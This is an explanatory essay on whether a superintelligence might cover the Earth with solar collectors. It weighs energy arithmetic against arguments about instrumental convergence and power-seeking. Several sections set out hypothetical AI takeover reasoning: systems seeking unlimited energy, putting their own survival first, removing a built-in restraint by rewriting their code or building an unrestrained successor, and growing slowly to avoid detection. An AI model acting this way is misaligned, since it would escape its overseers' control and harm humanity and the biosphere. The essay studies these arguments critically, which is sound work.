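# Would a superintelligence cover the Earth to harvest sunlight?

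## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Several AI researchers have said that such systems, or the industry that grows up around them, might cover the Earth's surface, including its forests and oceans, with solar collectors and computing machinery. A project of that size would destroy most of the biosphere, which is all living things on Earth, including humans, and their habitats. The claim rests partly on physics, because computers and factories need energy and sunlight is by far the largest flow of energy that reaches the planet. It also depends on what a superintelligence would do, and people disagree about that.

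The best-known statement comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and for years its chief scientist. The journalist Cade Metz reported it in *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of the people who built modern AI, and David Stairs reprints the passage on the website Design-Altruism-Project. Sutskever calls it "fairly likely" that data centres (buildings full of networked computers) and power stations will before long cover "the entire surface of the Earth". He reasons that a data centre running many AIs, all much smarter than humans, can generate a great deal of value, so the first thing anyone will ask it is, "Can you please go and build another one?"

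This is an argument from replication. If each data centre can build one more in some fixed time, the number doubles over every such period. Starting from a single site of 10 square kilometres, 26 doublings would be enough to cover all 510 million square kilometres of the Earth's surface, including the sea. But the argument lacks a reason for anyone to want the last of those doublings. The first extra data centre is plainly worth having, but it is harder to explain why anyone would replace the last wheat field with another, unless whoever gave the order didn't need wheat. Stairs, who put data centres at about 1% of the world's electricity use in 2020, objects that the ends they serve, wealth and convenience, are neither sustainable nor justifiable on a planet with dwindling resources. That is a fair reason to dislike the outcome, but it would restrain a superintelligence only if the shortage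 also limited the machines, or if they cared about the justification.

Sutskever said much the same on camera, in interviews with the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei. In a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Ilya the AI scientist shaping the world*, he says he thinks it "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres will cover the Earth's whole surface. The interviews appear in her documentary *iHuman*, and a short film from the same material, The Guardian's *Ilya*, came out on 2 November 2023. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the interviews took place between 2016 and 2019, some years before ChatGPT was released.

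The film gives a different reason. In it, Sutskever says that humans have a lot of affection for animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He expects the same relation by default between people and AI systems that are "operating on their own behalf". He also says that if developers fail to give the earliest such systems the right goals, natural selection will favour those that put their own survival first. The film's version depends on misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what its makers intended) building data centres without being asked, whereas the book's version could come true with obedient AI and customers eager for more data centres.

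### Older forms of the idea

The idea of a society that gathers all the light it can was part of the search for extraterrestrial life long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilization whose needs kept growing would eventually surround its star with collectors. He also suggested that astronomers might find it by its infrared glow, since the energy has to leave as heat after use. People now call this a Dyson swarm. Around the Sun, it would be a vast number of orbiting collectors that together intercept most of the light. The more common name, Dyson sphere, suggests a solid shell, which Dyson did not have in mind.

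Four years later the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by the power they use. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, or joules per second. Kardashev's Type II civilization uses the full output of its star, and Type III that of a galaxy. His Type I was close to humanity's own consumption at the time, but later writers raised the threshold. Foresight Institute's *More energy* uses the label for a civilization that runs on all the sunlight that hits the Earth, roughly 10^17 watts, which, taken literally, would leave none for plants.

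The worry about living things came from nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler wrote about machines of molecular size that could build copies of themselves. He warned that artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, could out-compete real plants and crowd the biosphere "with an inedible foliage". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes the passage at length. A solar cell captures more of the light than a leaf does, so one that could copy itself as readily as a plant might win the ordinary ecological competition for ground. Such foliage could spread like a weed, without any intelligence. A superintelligence could plan, and could make collectors in factories without waiting for anyone to invent a self-copying leaf.

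### The same prospect as a hope

Dyson himself later described nearly the same plant as a blessing. In an essay that Econlib (2007) excerpted, he imagined crops with silicon leaves that turn sunlight into chemical energy ten times as efficiently as natural plants, so that growers would need a tenth of the land for the same biomass. Dyson assumed that demand for biomass was fixed, so greater efficiency freed land, whereas Drexler's plants had no such limit and spread wherever they could. Much of the dispute over superintelligence is about which case it would resemble.

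Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also spoke of the prospect without alarm. In July 2025 he told the comedian Theo Von, on Von's podcast, about visiting a data centre under construction in Abilene, Texas, that would draw about one gigawatt (a billion watts). In a passage printed in The Daily Grail's *Future Slop*, Altman guessed that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time", but immediately doubted it, suggesting that people might put them in space or build "a big Dyson sphere around the solar system". He was sure only that the world needs far more computing, and said he did not know where it would go. Some coverage made this sound more certain. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, lists it as a prediction that demand for computation will require covering the planet, with space as a later possibility. By November, Witt (2025)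 had used the line in The New Yorker to introduce *Information Overload*, a report on how AI data centres drain the electrical grid.

Altman's guess is weaker than Sutskever's because he said "a lot of the world" rather than the entire surface, and he pictured people building for their own use. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, found the interview hopeful on the whole, with humans still the "main characters" of their own story, but noted that neither man discussed the possibility that AI might push humans into supporting roles.

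The Daily Grail, less politely, called the vision deluded and objected that a shell of carbon beyond Neptune, as thick as an eggshell, would need ten times the mass of the solar system. Its arithmetic is wrong. The mass it gives, about 1.2 × 10^29 grams, is roughly that of twenty Earths, and Jupiter alone has the mass of more than three hundred, though it is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for a shell. A swarm also needs no closed shell and would orbit much nearer the Sun. The site's complaint about priorities is harder to dismiss. Asked about the environmental impact of AI, Altman answered that AI would help to bring about nuclear fusion, and that burning a little more gas in the meantime would be worth it. If fusion came, it would remove the need to collect sunlight, but data centres would still take up land and give off heat.

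### Four ways to lose the biosphere

Growing demand for energy could destroy the biosphere in four ways, and the phrase "covering the Earth" suggests only one of them.

The simplest way this would do harm is by covering the Earth's surface. Panels, factories and data centres would replace plants on land and plankton at sea, and food chains would fail from the bottom up. The damage grows with the area covered, so a half-covered Earth could keep some of its life.

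Industry could heat the Earth without solar panels, because nearly all the energy that machines use eventually becomes waste heat, which the planet must radiate to space. Enough industry would therefore kill forests and reefs even where nobody had built anything. Altman's fusion plants would add to this heating, because they would release heat that the Earth would not have received from sunlight.

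A superintelligence could also block the sunlight without covering the ground. A Dyson swarm would do this from space if it left no gap for light to reach the Earth. Freitas analyzes "gray dust", airborne machines that would build copies of themselves from the air, run on sunlight and together blot out the Sun. He thinks they would be very difficult to design but possible in theory. They would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because air contains only traces of anything else they could use. Freitas checked three published nanomachine components and found that those four elements made up 91% of the weight of one, but less than 40% of each of the other two. Moving industry into orbit might not save the Earth, because it would keep the buildings and heat off the planet but could still block its sunlight.

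Lastly, machines could consume the biosphere as fuel or raw material, which Freitas calls "ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem. By his figures, living matter is about 23% carbon by weight and the Earth's crust only about 0.03%, so a machine built mainly of carbon could get far more of its material from a forest than from the same weight of rock. But the crust is more than a quarter silicon, and the human body contains almost none. A superintelligence that made its solar panels from silicon would therefore have little reason to use trees as raw material, though it might still clear them away. The biosphere would also be a poor source of fuel. Freitas estimates that burning all of it at once would release about 10^23 joules, and at his figure for incoming sunlight, 1.75 × 10^17 watts, the Sun delivers that much in under a week.

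Freitas was writing about microscopic robots, not AI. He thought machines able to eat every kind of living thing would be hard to design and very unlikely to arise by accident. Their heat would also make them detectable. With the chemistry he considered most likely, they would need about 20 months to convert the whole biosphere if they warmed the Earth by only about 4 °C, and working faster would warm it more. He concluded that vigilant monitoring would leave time for a defence.

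### The steps the claim needs

Even if a superintelligence could destroy the biosphere by harvesting sunlight, we should expect it to do so only if four conditions all hold: it wants more energy, it can get it, it takes it from the Earth, and it has no sufficient reason to stop.

A machine can "want" energy in the sense that it reliably picks actions that bring it more, even if it feels nothing. Energy would be an instrumental goal, which the system pursues only because it helps with other goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to driving, where people have countless destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. In an old thought experiment, retold in Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, a computer whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, tries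 to turn the whole Earth into one giant computer to improve its chances. The example depends on the goal having no limit. A system that would settle for a decent attempt, or for a fixed amount of computing time, would have no such use for the Earth, so one question is whether real systems would have unlimited goals.

A superintelligence would also need the ability to cover the Earth, which would require mines, factories and robots on an enormous scale. Humans would have to agree, fail to notice or be defeated. Freitas's reassurance is weaker here because he relied on the difficulty of the design and on watchful authorities, and a superintelligence would be better than any human team at solving the design and avoiding detection. He even describes how replicators would escape early detection, by growing slowly enough to stay cool.

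Even a system that wants the energy and can get it might look elsewhere, since the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Altman himself mentioned space, and Elon Musk plans to put data centres there. The claim holds only if the Earth is worth taking anyway, because it is nearer or quicker to use, or because the system takes everything.

The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence would have no reason to stop. It might leave the Earth alone because it cares about living things, because its makers built in a limit that works, because it has made a deal with humans, or because the planet is too small to be worth the trouble. The argument doesn't require it to hate humans, only to be indifferent to them, as in the highway comparison. In the version where people keep ordering data centres, "no reason to stop" means something different, because many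 people might want to stop but be unable to make the others stop.

The probability of the whole claim is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance, the claim has about a one in four chance. Greater capability can also make one step more likely and another less likely, because a more capable system could more easily cover the Earth but could also more easily leave for the far larger supply of energy in space. But a system that wants unlimited energy has a reason to take both.

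## How much solar energy is there, and how much does life use?

The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the Earth catches very little of it. Two lengths are enough to work out how little. Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun, with a radius *d* equal to the Earth's distance from it, 149.6 million kilometres. All the Sun's light passes through that sphere, which has an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with a radius *R* of 6,371 kilometres, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the light is the one area divided by the other:

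π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives this fraction as 4.54 × 10^-10. He credits the number to an OpenAI model, and it is correct.

Multiplying this share by the Sun's output gives about 174 petawatts (a petawatt, PW, is 10^15 watts). Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, this is 340 watts per square metre. That is a quarter of the strength of direct sunlight above the atmosphere, because a sphere has four times the area of a disc of the same radius. The Earth reflects about 29% of the light (its albedo) and absorbs the rest. Turyshev (2026), in *An Information—Thermodynamic Accounting Framework for Planetary Biosphere Productivity*, calculates that the Earth absorbs 122 PW, based on 340.2 watts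 per square metre arriving and 100.0 being reflected.

| Flow of energy | Power in watts | Relative to sunlight reaching the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.2 billion times as much |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 (174 PW) | 100% |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.22 × 10^17 (122 PW) | 70% |
| Net primary production | 1.3 × 10^14 (130 TW) | 0.07% |
| Human energy use | 2 × 10^13 (20 TW) | 0.01% |
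| Human metabolism | 8 × 10^11 (0.8 TW) | 0.0005% |

Net primary production is the energy that plants and algae store each year after their own respiration, and almost all other life depends on it. Turyshev calculates it as 130 terawatts (a terawatt, TW, is 10^12 watts), starting from an estimate that plants and algae add 104.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year and counting 470,000 joules for every 12 grams of carbon. He gives no margin of error for either number, so the result is only a rough figure.

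The last row is eight billion bodies at about 100 watts each. The world's industry, transport and heating together use about 25 times as much energy as those bodies. That is still only about a seventh of what plants store, and about one part in 6,000 of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

### Leaves and solar cells

Plants store about 0.1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, while a typical commercial solar panel turns about 20% of the light that hits it into electricity. Part of that two-hundredfold gap is due to chemistry, but most of it is due to limits on where and when plants can grow.

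Photosynthesis works only with visible light, which carries about half the energy in sunlight. A plant also needs at least eight photons (particles of light) to fix one molecule of carbon dioxide. Eight average photons of visible light carry about 1,740 kilojoules per mole, and the plant stores about 470 of them, or 27%. That is 13 or 14% of the energy in sunlight, before several large losses. The plant burns some of its sugar to stay alive. In many species, including wheat and rice, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide sometimes binds oxygen instead, and undoing this wastes energy. Beyond a certain brightness, leaves can't use extra light. After these losses, the most efficient plants and algae store 3 to 6% of the energy in sunlight at their peak.

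In a solar cell, a photon above a threshold energy knocks an electron loose in a semiconductor, and the loose electrons form a current. Photons below the threshold contribute nothing, and those above it lose their surplus energy as heat. In ordinary sunlight, these two losses limit a cell with a single semiconductor to converting about a third of the light's energy. Engineers can raise the limit by stacking materials with different thresholds. An ideal two-layer cell could reach about 46%, and the best perovskite versions, which use a cheap class of crystal, have reached 28% in the laboratory. Experimental six-layer cells have reached about 39% in ordinary sunlight and over 47% in concentrated light, so there is room to double the efficiency of commercial panels.

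The comparison so far favors the panel unfairly, because a plant stores its energy as fuel and a panel does not. A 2011 study in *Science* corrected for this by having the panels make hydrogen from water. It started with panels that were 18% efficient and subtracted the losses from the Sun's changing angle, from splitting the water, and from the poor match between the panels and the water-splitting equipment. That left an efficiency of about 10 or 11%. The best crops, which belong to the same group as maize, reach 4.3% at the height of the growing season, so the panel is then only about two and a half times as efficient as the plant.

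But most of the Earth is less productive than a good field in midsummer. The sea covers 71% of it and produces about a third as much organic matter per square metre as the land, because it lacks nutrients. Large parts of the land are too dry or too cold for much to grow, and winter stops growth over much of the rest. Some of the light the Earth absorbs never reaches the ground, because the air and clouds absorb it first. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014), a paper on how to look for alien industry, concludes that in most places life runs short of fresh water, phosphorus or nitrogen before it runs short of light. A finished solar panel needs none of these, so it can work at full strength where almost nothing grows.

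The same paper gives a figure of around 5% for the solar energy that the biosphere captures for its metabolism. That figure counts all the light that lands on plants and algae, whereas the 0.1% figure counts only the energy they store. The 5% is derived in a companion paper, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (Wright, Griffith and colleagues, 2014), which starts from an estimate that photosynthesis generates 2 × 10^14 watts at about 2% efficiency. Plants and algae must therefore intercept about 10^16 watts, which is 5 or 6% of the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere. Storing 2% of that light gives the 0.1% figure.

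Two smaller differences remain. Wright and colleagues divide by the sunlight that arrives at the Earth, while Turyshev divides by the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Wright and colleagues' figure of 200 TW is higher than Turyshev's 130 TW, probably because it includes the energy that plants use themselves.

Collectors that took the other 95% of the light would still harm life, because that light warms the ground and the sea and drives the wind and the rain. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (Frank, Alberti and Kleidon, 2017) describes a chain in which sunlight moves air and water, this movement brings water and nutrients to living things, and human societies feed on what grows. Wind turbines and farms take energy from later steps in the chain, while solar panels take it directly from sunlight. Panels can therefore deliver much more energy, but enough of them could disturb every later step.

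### Panels on all the land

Binder (2026) estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* that a solar power system covering all the land would produce about 6 PW. Damon Binder is a physicist at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* about his work on how quickly AI and robots could expand the economy.

Binder's figures for a single panel lead to the same total. A well-lit site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. His panel converts 25% of that, and he multiplies by 0.8 to allow for dust, hot weather and losses in the wiring:

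200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

The Earth has 149 million square kilometres of land, so the total is 5.96 PW, about 300 times what humanity uses today and 45 times net primary production. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, 6 PW could power the equivalent of 300 trillion brains.

The estimate is somewhat high. Land receives an average of about 185 watts per square metre, rather than 200. Binder's panel is a thin plastic film containing perovskite cells, which nobody yet makes at scale, and current commercial panels are closer to 20% efficient. The 149 million square kilometres also include Antarctica. Correcting for all three lowers the total to about 4 PW, and excluding mountainsides and access roads would lower it further. But even 4 PW is 200 times present human energy use, so these corrections hardly affect the argument.

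Materials could matter more. Binder estimates that a 6 PW system would need about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, mostly for cables and converters. He concludes that copper would become a constraint only once collectors covered most of the land. His table suggests this would happen sooner, because it lists world copper resources of 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for about 28% of the land. Tin would run short near 1 PW. Present reserves of caesium and iodine, which are used in the perovskite, would run out at around 100 TW, though the sea holds plenty of iodine and other designs could do without caesium.

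None of these is a hard limit. Reserves include only what would be profitable to mine today, and engineers could replace much of the copper with aluminium. Still, reaching 6 PW would require new deposits or new designs, as well as a great deal of construction.

### Deserts, forests and oceans

A builder who only wanted cheap electricity would start in the deserts, which have the strongest sunlight, few clouds and little to clear away. Broadly defined, deserts cover about a third of the land. At 40 watts per square metre, they could supply about 2 PW, a hundred times what humanity uses now. Deserts have their own plants and animals, but losing those species would not end most life on Earth.

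Farmland and pasture would probably come next, since people have already levelled and cleared them and run roads and power lines to them. Frank and colleagues cite an estimate that humans have taken over more than half of the Earth's land surface. If collectors spread because someone was buying electricity, they might well displace crops and cattle before other living things, and the first people affected would be those who could not outbid data centre operators for a field.

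Forests are worse sites. They cover about 40 million square kilometres and could yield at most about 1.5 petawatts, and probably less, because tropical forests are often cloudy and northern ones have long, dark winters. Clearing the trees would also take work. A superintelligence that needed only two or three petawatts would therefore have a reason to leave most forests standing, even if it did not care about them.

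The sea has the most room for solar panels. With Binder's panel and average sunlight of 185 watts per square metre, it could supply about 13 PW, more than twice as much as the land. But it is also the hardest place to build, because the panels need floating platforms that can survive storms and salt. Floating panels already work on reservoirs, where one analyst puts the extra cost at 10 to 15% or more, and a few float in the sea close to islands, for example in the Maldives. The open ocean would be harder and more expensive. Binder estimates that a system with storage takes nearly six times as much energy to build if it sends its power 3,000 kilometres instead of 100. Data centres could avoid most of that extra energy by floating beside the panels.

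The ocean produces less life per square metre than the land, so covering a given area of it would destroy less. But covering the whole ocean would remove nearly half of the world's net primary production.

Land and sea together could yield about 19 PW, or roughly a thousand times present human use. If human energy use kept doubling, solar collectors would fill the deserts after between six and seven doublings and everything else, including forests and oceans, after only about three more, unless the heat stopped the growth first. An industry that built in the deserts first would therefore spare the forests for a while, but not for long if it kept growing at the same rate.

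### The biosphere as fuel

Freitas's round figure of 10^23 joules for burning the whole biosphere looks about five times too high. The usual estimate is that living things hold about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Turyshev's figure of 470,000 joules per 12 grams of carbon is about 39 million joules per kilogram, so burning the whole biosphere would release about 2 × 10^22 joules. Even this is somewhat high, because living matter is wet and drying it uses some of the heat.

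The Earth receives 2 × 10^22 joules of sunlight in about a day and a half. The Sun emits that much energy in under a ten-thousandth of a second.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, suggests in *But why would the AI kill us* that the biosphere might still be worth burning for a quick boost of energy. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day, but warns that he has not done the calculation for years. His figure is roughly right for land. Nearly all living matter by weight is on land or beneath it, and it holds about 118 MJ per square metre of land, or 144 MJ if the microbes deep underground are included. A day's sunlight at ground level averages about 16 MJ per square metre, so the ratio is between seven and nine.

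The figure is too high for the globe as a whole. Averaged over land and sea, living matter holds about 42 MJ per square metre, less than three days' sunlight at ground level. The boost almost disappears in the ocean, where life contains only about 6 billion tonnes of carbon. Living matter there holds less than 1 MJ per square metre, about what the Sun delivers in an hour.

The boost would be large for a young industry with few solar panels but trivial for one that already had panels everywhere. At the present rate of human energy use, 2 × 10^22 joules would last more than 30 years. The living matter in an average forest contains roughly 7 kilograms of carbon per square metre. Burning it in power stations that turned 40% of the heat into electricity would yield about as much electricity as panels on the same ground would deliver in five weeks. That might cover some of the cost of clearing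 the forest, but it would hardly be the reason to do so.

Even a young industry that needed energy quickly would have better fuels than living matter. Binder's table lists fossil fuel reserves of about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly twice as much as in everything alive, and total resources of at least 7,500 billion. Coal is also drier than living matter and concentrated in thick seams, while the biosphere is spread thinly over half a billion square kilometres. If machines could use fusion, the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in seawater would release about 700 million times as much energy as burning the whole biosphere.

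## Why would a superintelligence want ever more energy?

Solar panels on all the Earth's land and sea could supply about a thousand times as much power as humanity uses, but a superintelligence would build them only if it had some use for the electricity. The usual argument is that almost any system would want energy as a means to its other goals. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012 and 2014, calling it instrumental convergence. Bostrom also listed other goals that most systems would share, such as staying in operation and improving their own abilities.

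### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to energy, the argument needs five premises:

1. A superintelligence has goals in the outside world and picks the actions that it expects to serve them best.
2. Those goals could be almost anything, because intelligence does not make a system want one thing rather than another. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Almost every goal involves computing, building or moving something, and all of these take energy.
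4. A more intelligent system is more likely to notice this, and better at finding energy.
5. The extra energy is worth more to the system than it costs to get.

People have disputed most of these premises. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow questions the first, asking why a machine that writes emails or directs air traffic would need to want anything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that intelligence may not require goals, but expects people to build goal-directed systems anyway, because a machine that can carry out a long plan by itself can replace human labour. The second premise is only about which goals are possible. Developers do not choose goals at random, and a system they train for a task may well end up wanting to do that task.

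The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which is often left out. Something can be useful to have but not useful to pursue. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take. A robot whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to hoard resources on the way.

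One reply is that getting energy would have far smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than getting a billion dollars would have for Gallow. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the system does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about its desires. That is right about scruples but less convincing about effort, because better technology gets more energy from the same work whatever the system wants.

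### Some energy, more energy, or all of it

A superintelligence would certainly find some energy useful, since no computer runs without it. Whether it would always find more energy at least slightly useful depends on its goal. Even if it did, it would take all it could get only if the benefit of the last, least useful part still outweighed the drawbacks of getting it, including any damage to other things it values.

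Thorstad makes a similar distinction about power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He argues that to predict catastrophe, one must show that AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, not just that they would find power useful or sometimes pursue it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which seek power without wiping out every competitor, perhaps because they put at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

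How much a superintelligence would gain from more energy depends on its goal. Suppose one system wants as many paperclips as possible, Bostrom's stock example of an arbitrary goal, and each terawatt of power adds one unit of value. A second system wants to find a cure for one disease. Finding the cure is worth one unit in total, and each terawatt of computing halves the remaining chance of failure, so the first terawatt adds 1/2, the second adds 1/4, and the *n*th adds 1/2^*n*.

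Now suppose a terawatt is worth collecting only if it adds more than a thousandth of a unit. The paperclip system never stops, because its 19,000th terawatt adds as much as its first. The system looking for a cure stops at 9 TW, less than half of what humanity uses now, because the ninth terawatt adds 1/512 of a unit and the tenth would add only 1/1,024. If the threshold were a million times lower, that system would stop at 29 TW.

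But the chance of achieving a goal can level off more slowly than that. Suppose that after *n* terawatts the chance of failure is 1/(*n* + 1), so that it falls to a half after one terawatt and to a tenth after nine. The *n*th terawatt then adds 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) to the chance of success.

| Goal | Stops at, if each terawatt costs a thousandth of a unit | Stops at, if each terawatt costs a billionth of a unit |
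|---|---|---|
| Value in proportion to energy | Never | Never |
| Each terawatt halves the chance of failure | 9 TW | 29 TW |
| Chance of failure is 1/(*n* + 1) | 31 TW | about 31,600 TW |

The last figure is more than solar panels covering all the land and sea could supply. So a goal that levels off protects the Earth only if it levels off quickly or energy stays hard to obtain. If energy took no effort or resources to obtain, neither version of the cure-seeking system would ever stop, because more energy would always help a little.

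A system with several goals seeks as much energy as the most demanding of them calls for. Suppose the cure-seeking system also likes paperclips slightly, so that each terawatt used to make them is worth a millionth of a unit to it. This makes no difference while the downsides of collecting a terawatt amount to a thousandth of a unit. Once they fall to a billionth, the system will go on collecting energy for paperclips long after it has enough for the cure, unless it cares enough about something else to hold back.

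### A finished job that never quite finishes

Giving an AI a fixed target, such as exactly one million paperclips, might not make it stop when it reaches that number. Bostrom argued in 2014 that the AI could never be completely certain of its count, so it might make a few more in case some were missing, or build better and better computers to count them again. Gans (2018) retells this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*.

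How much energy this would take depends on what the system must give up to keep checking. If each new check catches half of the errors that the earlier ones missed, the benefit shrinks with each check, as it does for the system that halves its chance of failure. The system would therefore soon stop if checking used anything it needed for another purpose. Otherwise it would go on forever, which is why a single narrow goal is dangerous: nothing else competes for the energy. Repeated checks may also share a flaw, such as a faulty camera. Looking again would then be useless, and the system might want an entirely new kind of instrument.

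Developers could instead tell the system to accept any plan with, say, a 99% chance of success. It would then have no need to raise the odds further, but it would also have no reason to prefer a modest plan to an extravagant one if both met that threshold. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky points out that one acceptable plan is to build another machine without this restraint. Handing the work to that machine might take the least effort. The system could also rewrite its own code to remove the restraint.

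This shows only that the restraint might fail. A system that really is indifferent between acceptable plans might choose a modest one, and developers could add a rule requiring it to use as little energy as the job allows. The rule would have to count the energy used by any successor, because otherwise a plan that handed the job to a successor would appear to use very little.

The economist Joshua Gans gives a reason why a system might refuse to build that successor. He starts from a "jungle" economy, in which nobody trades and the stronger take from the weaker. In this model, an AI stronger than every human takes everything if more resources would still help it achieve its goal even when it has them all. Otherwise, it leaves some.

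Gans then asks how the AI became so strong. It begins with no power and has to use resources to gain some. If each step up in strength yields more resources than it uses, and the AI always has enough for the next step, it takes every step. But Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialized AIs, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. A paperclip AI that switched on such a specialist would face the same problem humans face with the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger and would want something else, so it would keep the resources for itself. The paperclip AI would then get no paperclips, whereas it would get some without the specialist, so it never switches the specialist on. It still uses research AIs, which it can control, and gets its materials through trade.

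The paperclip AI could try to give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it gained. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be sure its job was over and might keep gathering power in case it was needed again.

The result depends on the assumption that an AI improves itself by creating a separate AI. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if one AI can grow more powerful while keeping its original goals. An AI could also run more copies of itself, which would begin with the same goals, and a superintelligence might be better than humans at controlling its successors. Even if an AI held back, people could build the power-seeking specialist themselves. The argument does give a reason to doubt that a system would carelessly hand everything to an unrestrained successor, since even a system with modest aims could lose what it wanted to protect.

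### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to replace these examples with proofs. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), models the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and a choice of moves between them. An "optimal policy" is a rule for choosing moves that maximizes total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

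A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four states, and it cares only about which one. It can go straight to the first state, in which it is switched off, or to a junction that leads to any of the other three. If we randomly assign four different rewards, one to each state, the switched-off state gets the highest reward a quarter of the time, so the agent does best to avoid it in three quarters of cases. With 999 states beyond the junction, it does best to avoid being switched off in 99.9% of cases. In this sense, "most" goals favour keeping options open, which Turner and colleagues call power.

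The theorem requires the region with more options to contain a copy of the smaller region, once we relabel the states. It also assumes that the agent finds the best plan. Energy does not appear in the theorem, and the link to resources is a conjecture, in a passage that Thorstad quotes: agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This is plausible if more energy opens up more states.

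The theorem may not cover a trained AI system, because it assumes an optimal policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defends optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalize "highly intelligent agents", but no training method reliably produces a perfect planner for the real world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement of optimality and extends the result to any decision-maker that one can aim at different outcomes by changing a setting. These include decision-makers that choose by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This is closer to training, in which developers aim a system through its data and rewards. But the result still counts over all possible settings, while developers deliberately choose only a few.

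Thorstad illustrates this point by noting that he would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. If we swapped the values he puts on those outcomes, he would rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime. We can't infer from this how likely he is to commit one, because his upbringing did not shuffle his values. We can't use the theorem to work out how training shapes values either, because it doesn't model how values are trained or learned.

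In his other objection, he replaces the single switched-off state with a huge network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can wander for ever counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, and so that we could make AI safe by adding enough of these states. An intelligent agent would surely see that the states are all much alike, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would want.

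This is a good reason not to read the theorem as a forecast, but it does not show that a trained system would be content with little energy. The paperclip system in the worked example takes everything because each extra terawatt gives it more of what it wants, and that reasoning does not depend on counting goals.

### Random goals that do not favour resources

Gallow also imagines a superintelligence with random desires, but gets a different answer. He gives every possible complete history of the world a random score. Each score has the same average and the same spread above and below it, and knowing one score doesn't help predict any other. If the system then chooses by expected utility, it is exactly as likely to prefer one particular plan as another, even if one of them gathers resources.

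When the system has more than two plans to choose from, its choices show some biases. If the plans' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), it is somewhat more likely to pick plans that leave less to chance. In many simple decisions, it is also more likely to keep its present desires and to favour moves that leave it more choices later. Suppose it is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If it cares only about which prize it gets, it will usually wait on day one, because there is a nine in ten chance that the best prize is not the first.

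Gallow warns that this last bias need not favour gathering resources such as energy, even though energy makes more plans possible. The bias does not even always favour survival. A system that could play Russian roulette repeatedly, with a new choice each time it survived, would have more possible choices if it played than if it stayed safe and ended the game. Gallow concludes that we cannot tell by reasoning alone how a superintelligence would choose.

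However, nearly all of Gallow's random desires look unlike any goal that a person would give a machine or that training would be likely to produce. A system that wants paperclips would give a world with 1,001 of them almost the same score as a world with 1,000, but Gallow's random scores have no such pattern. Online, Gallow defended his method as the most natural he could find and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair question, but anyone who says that "most" goals favour resources has to answer it too.

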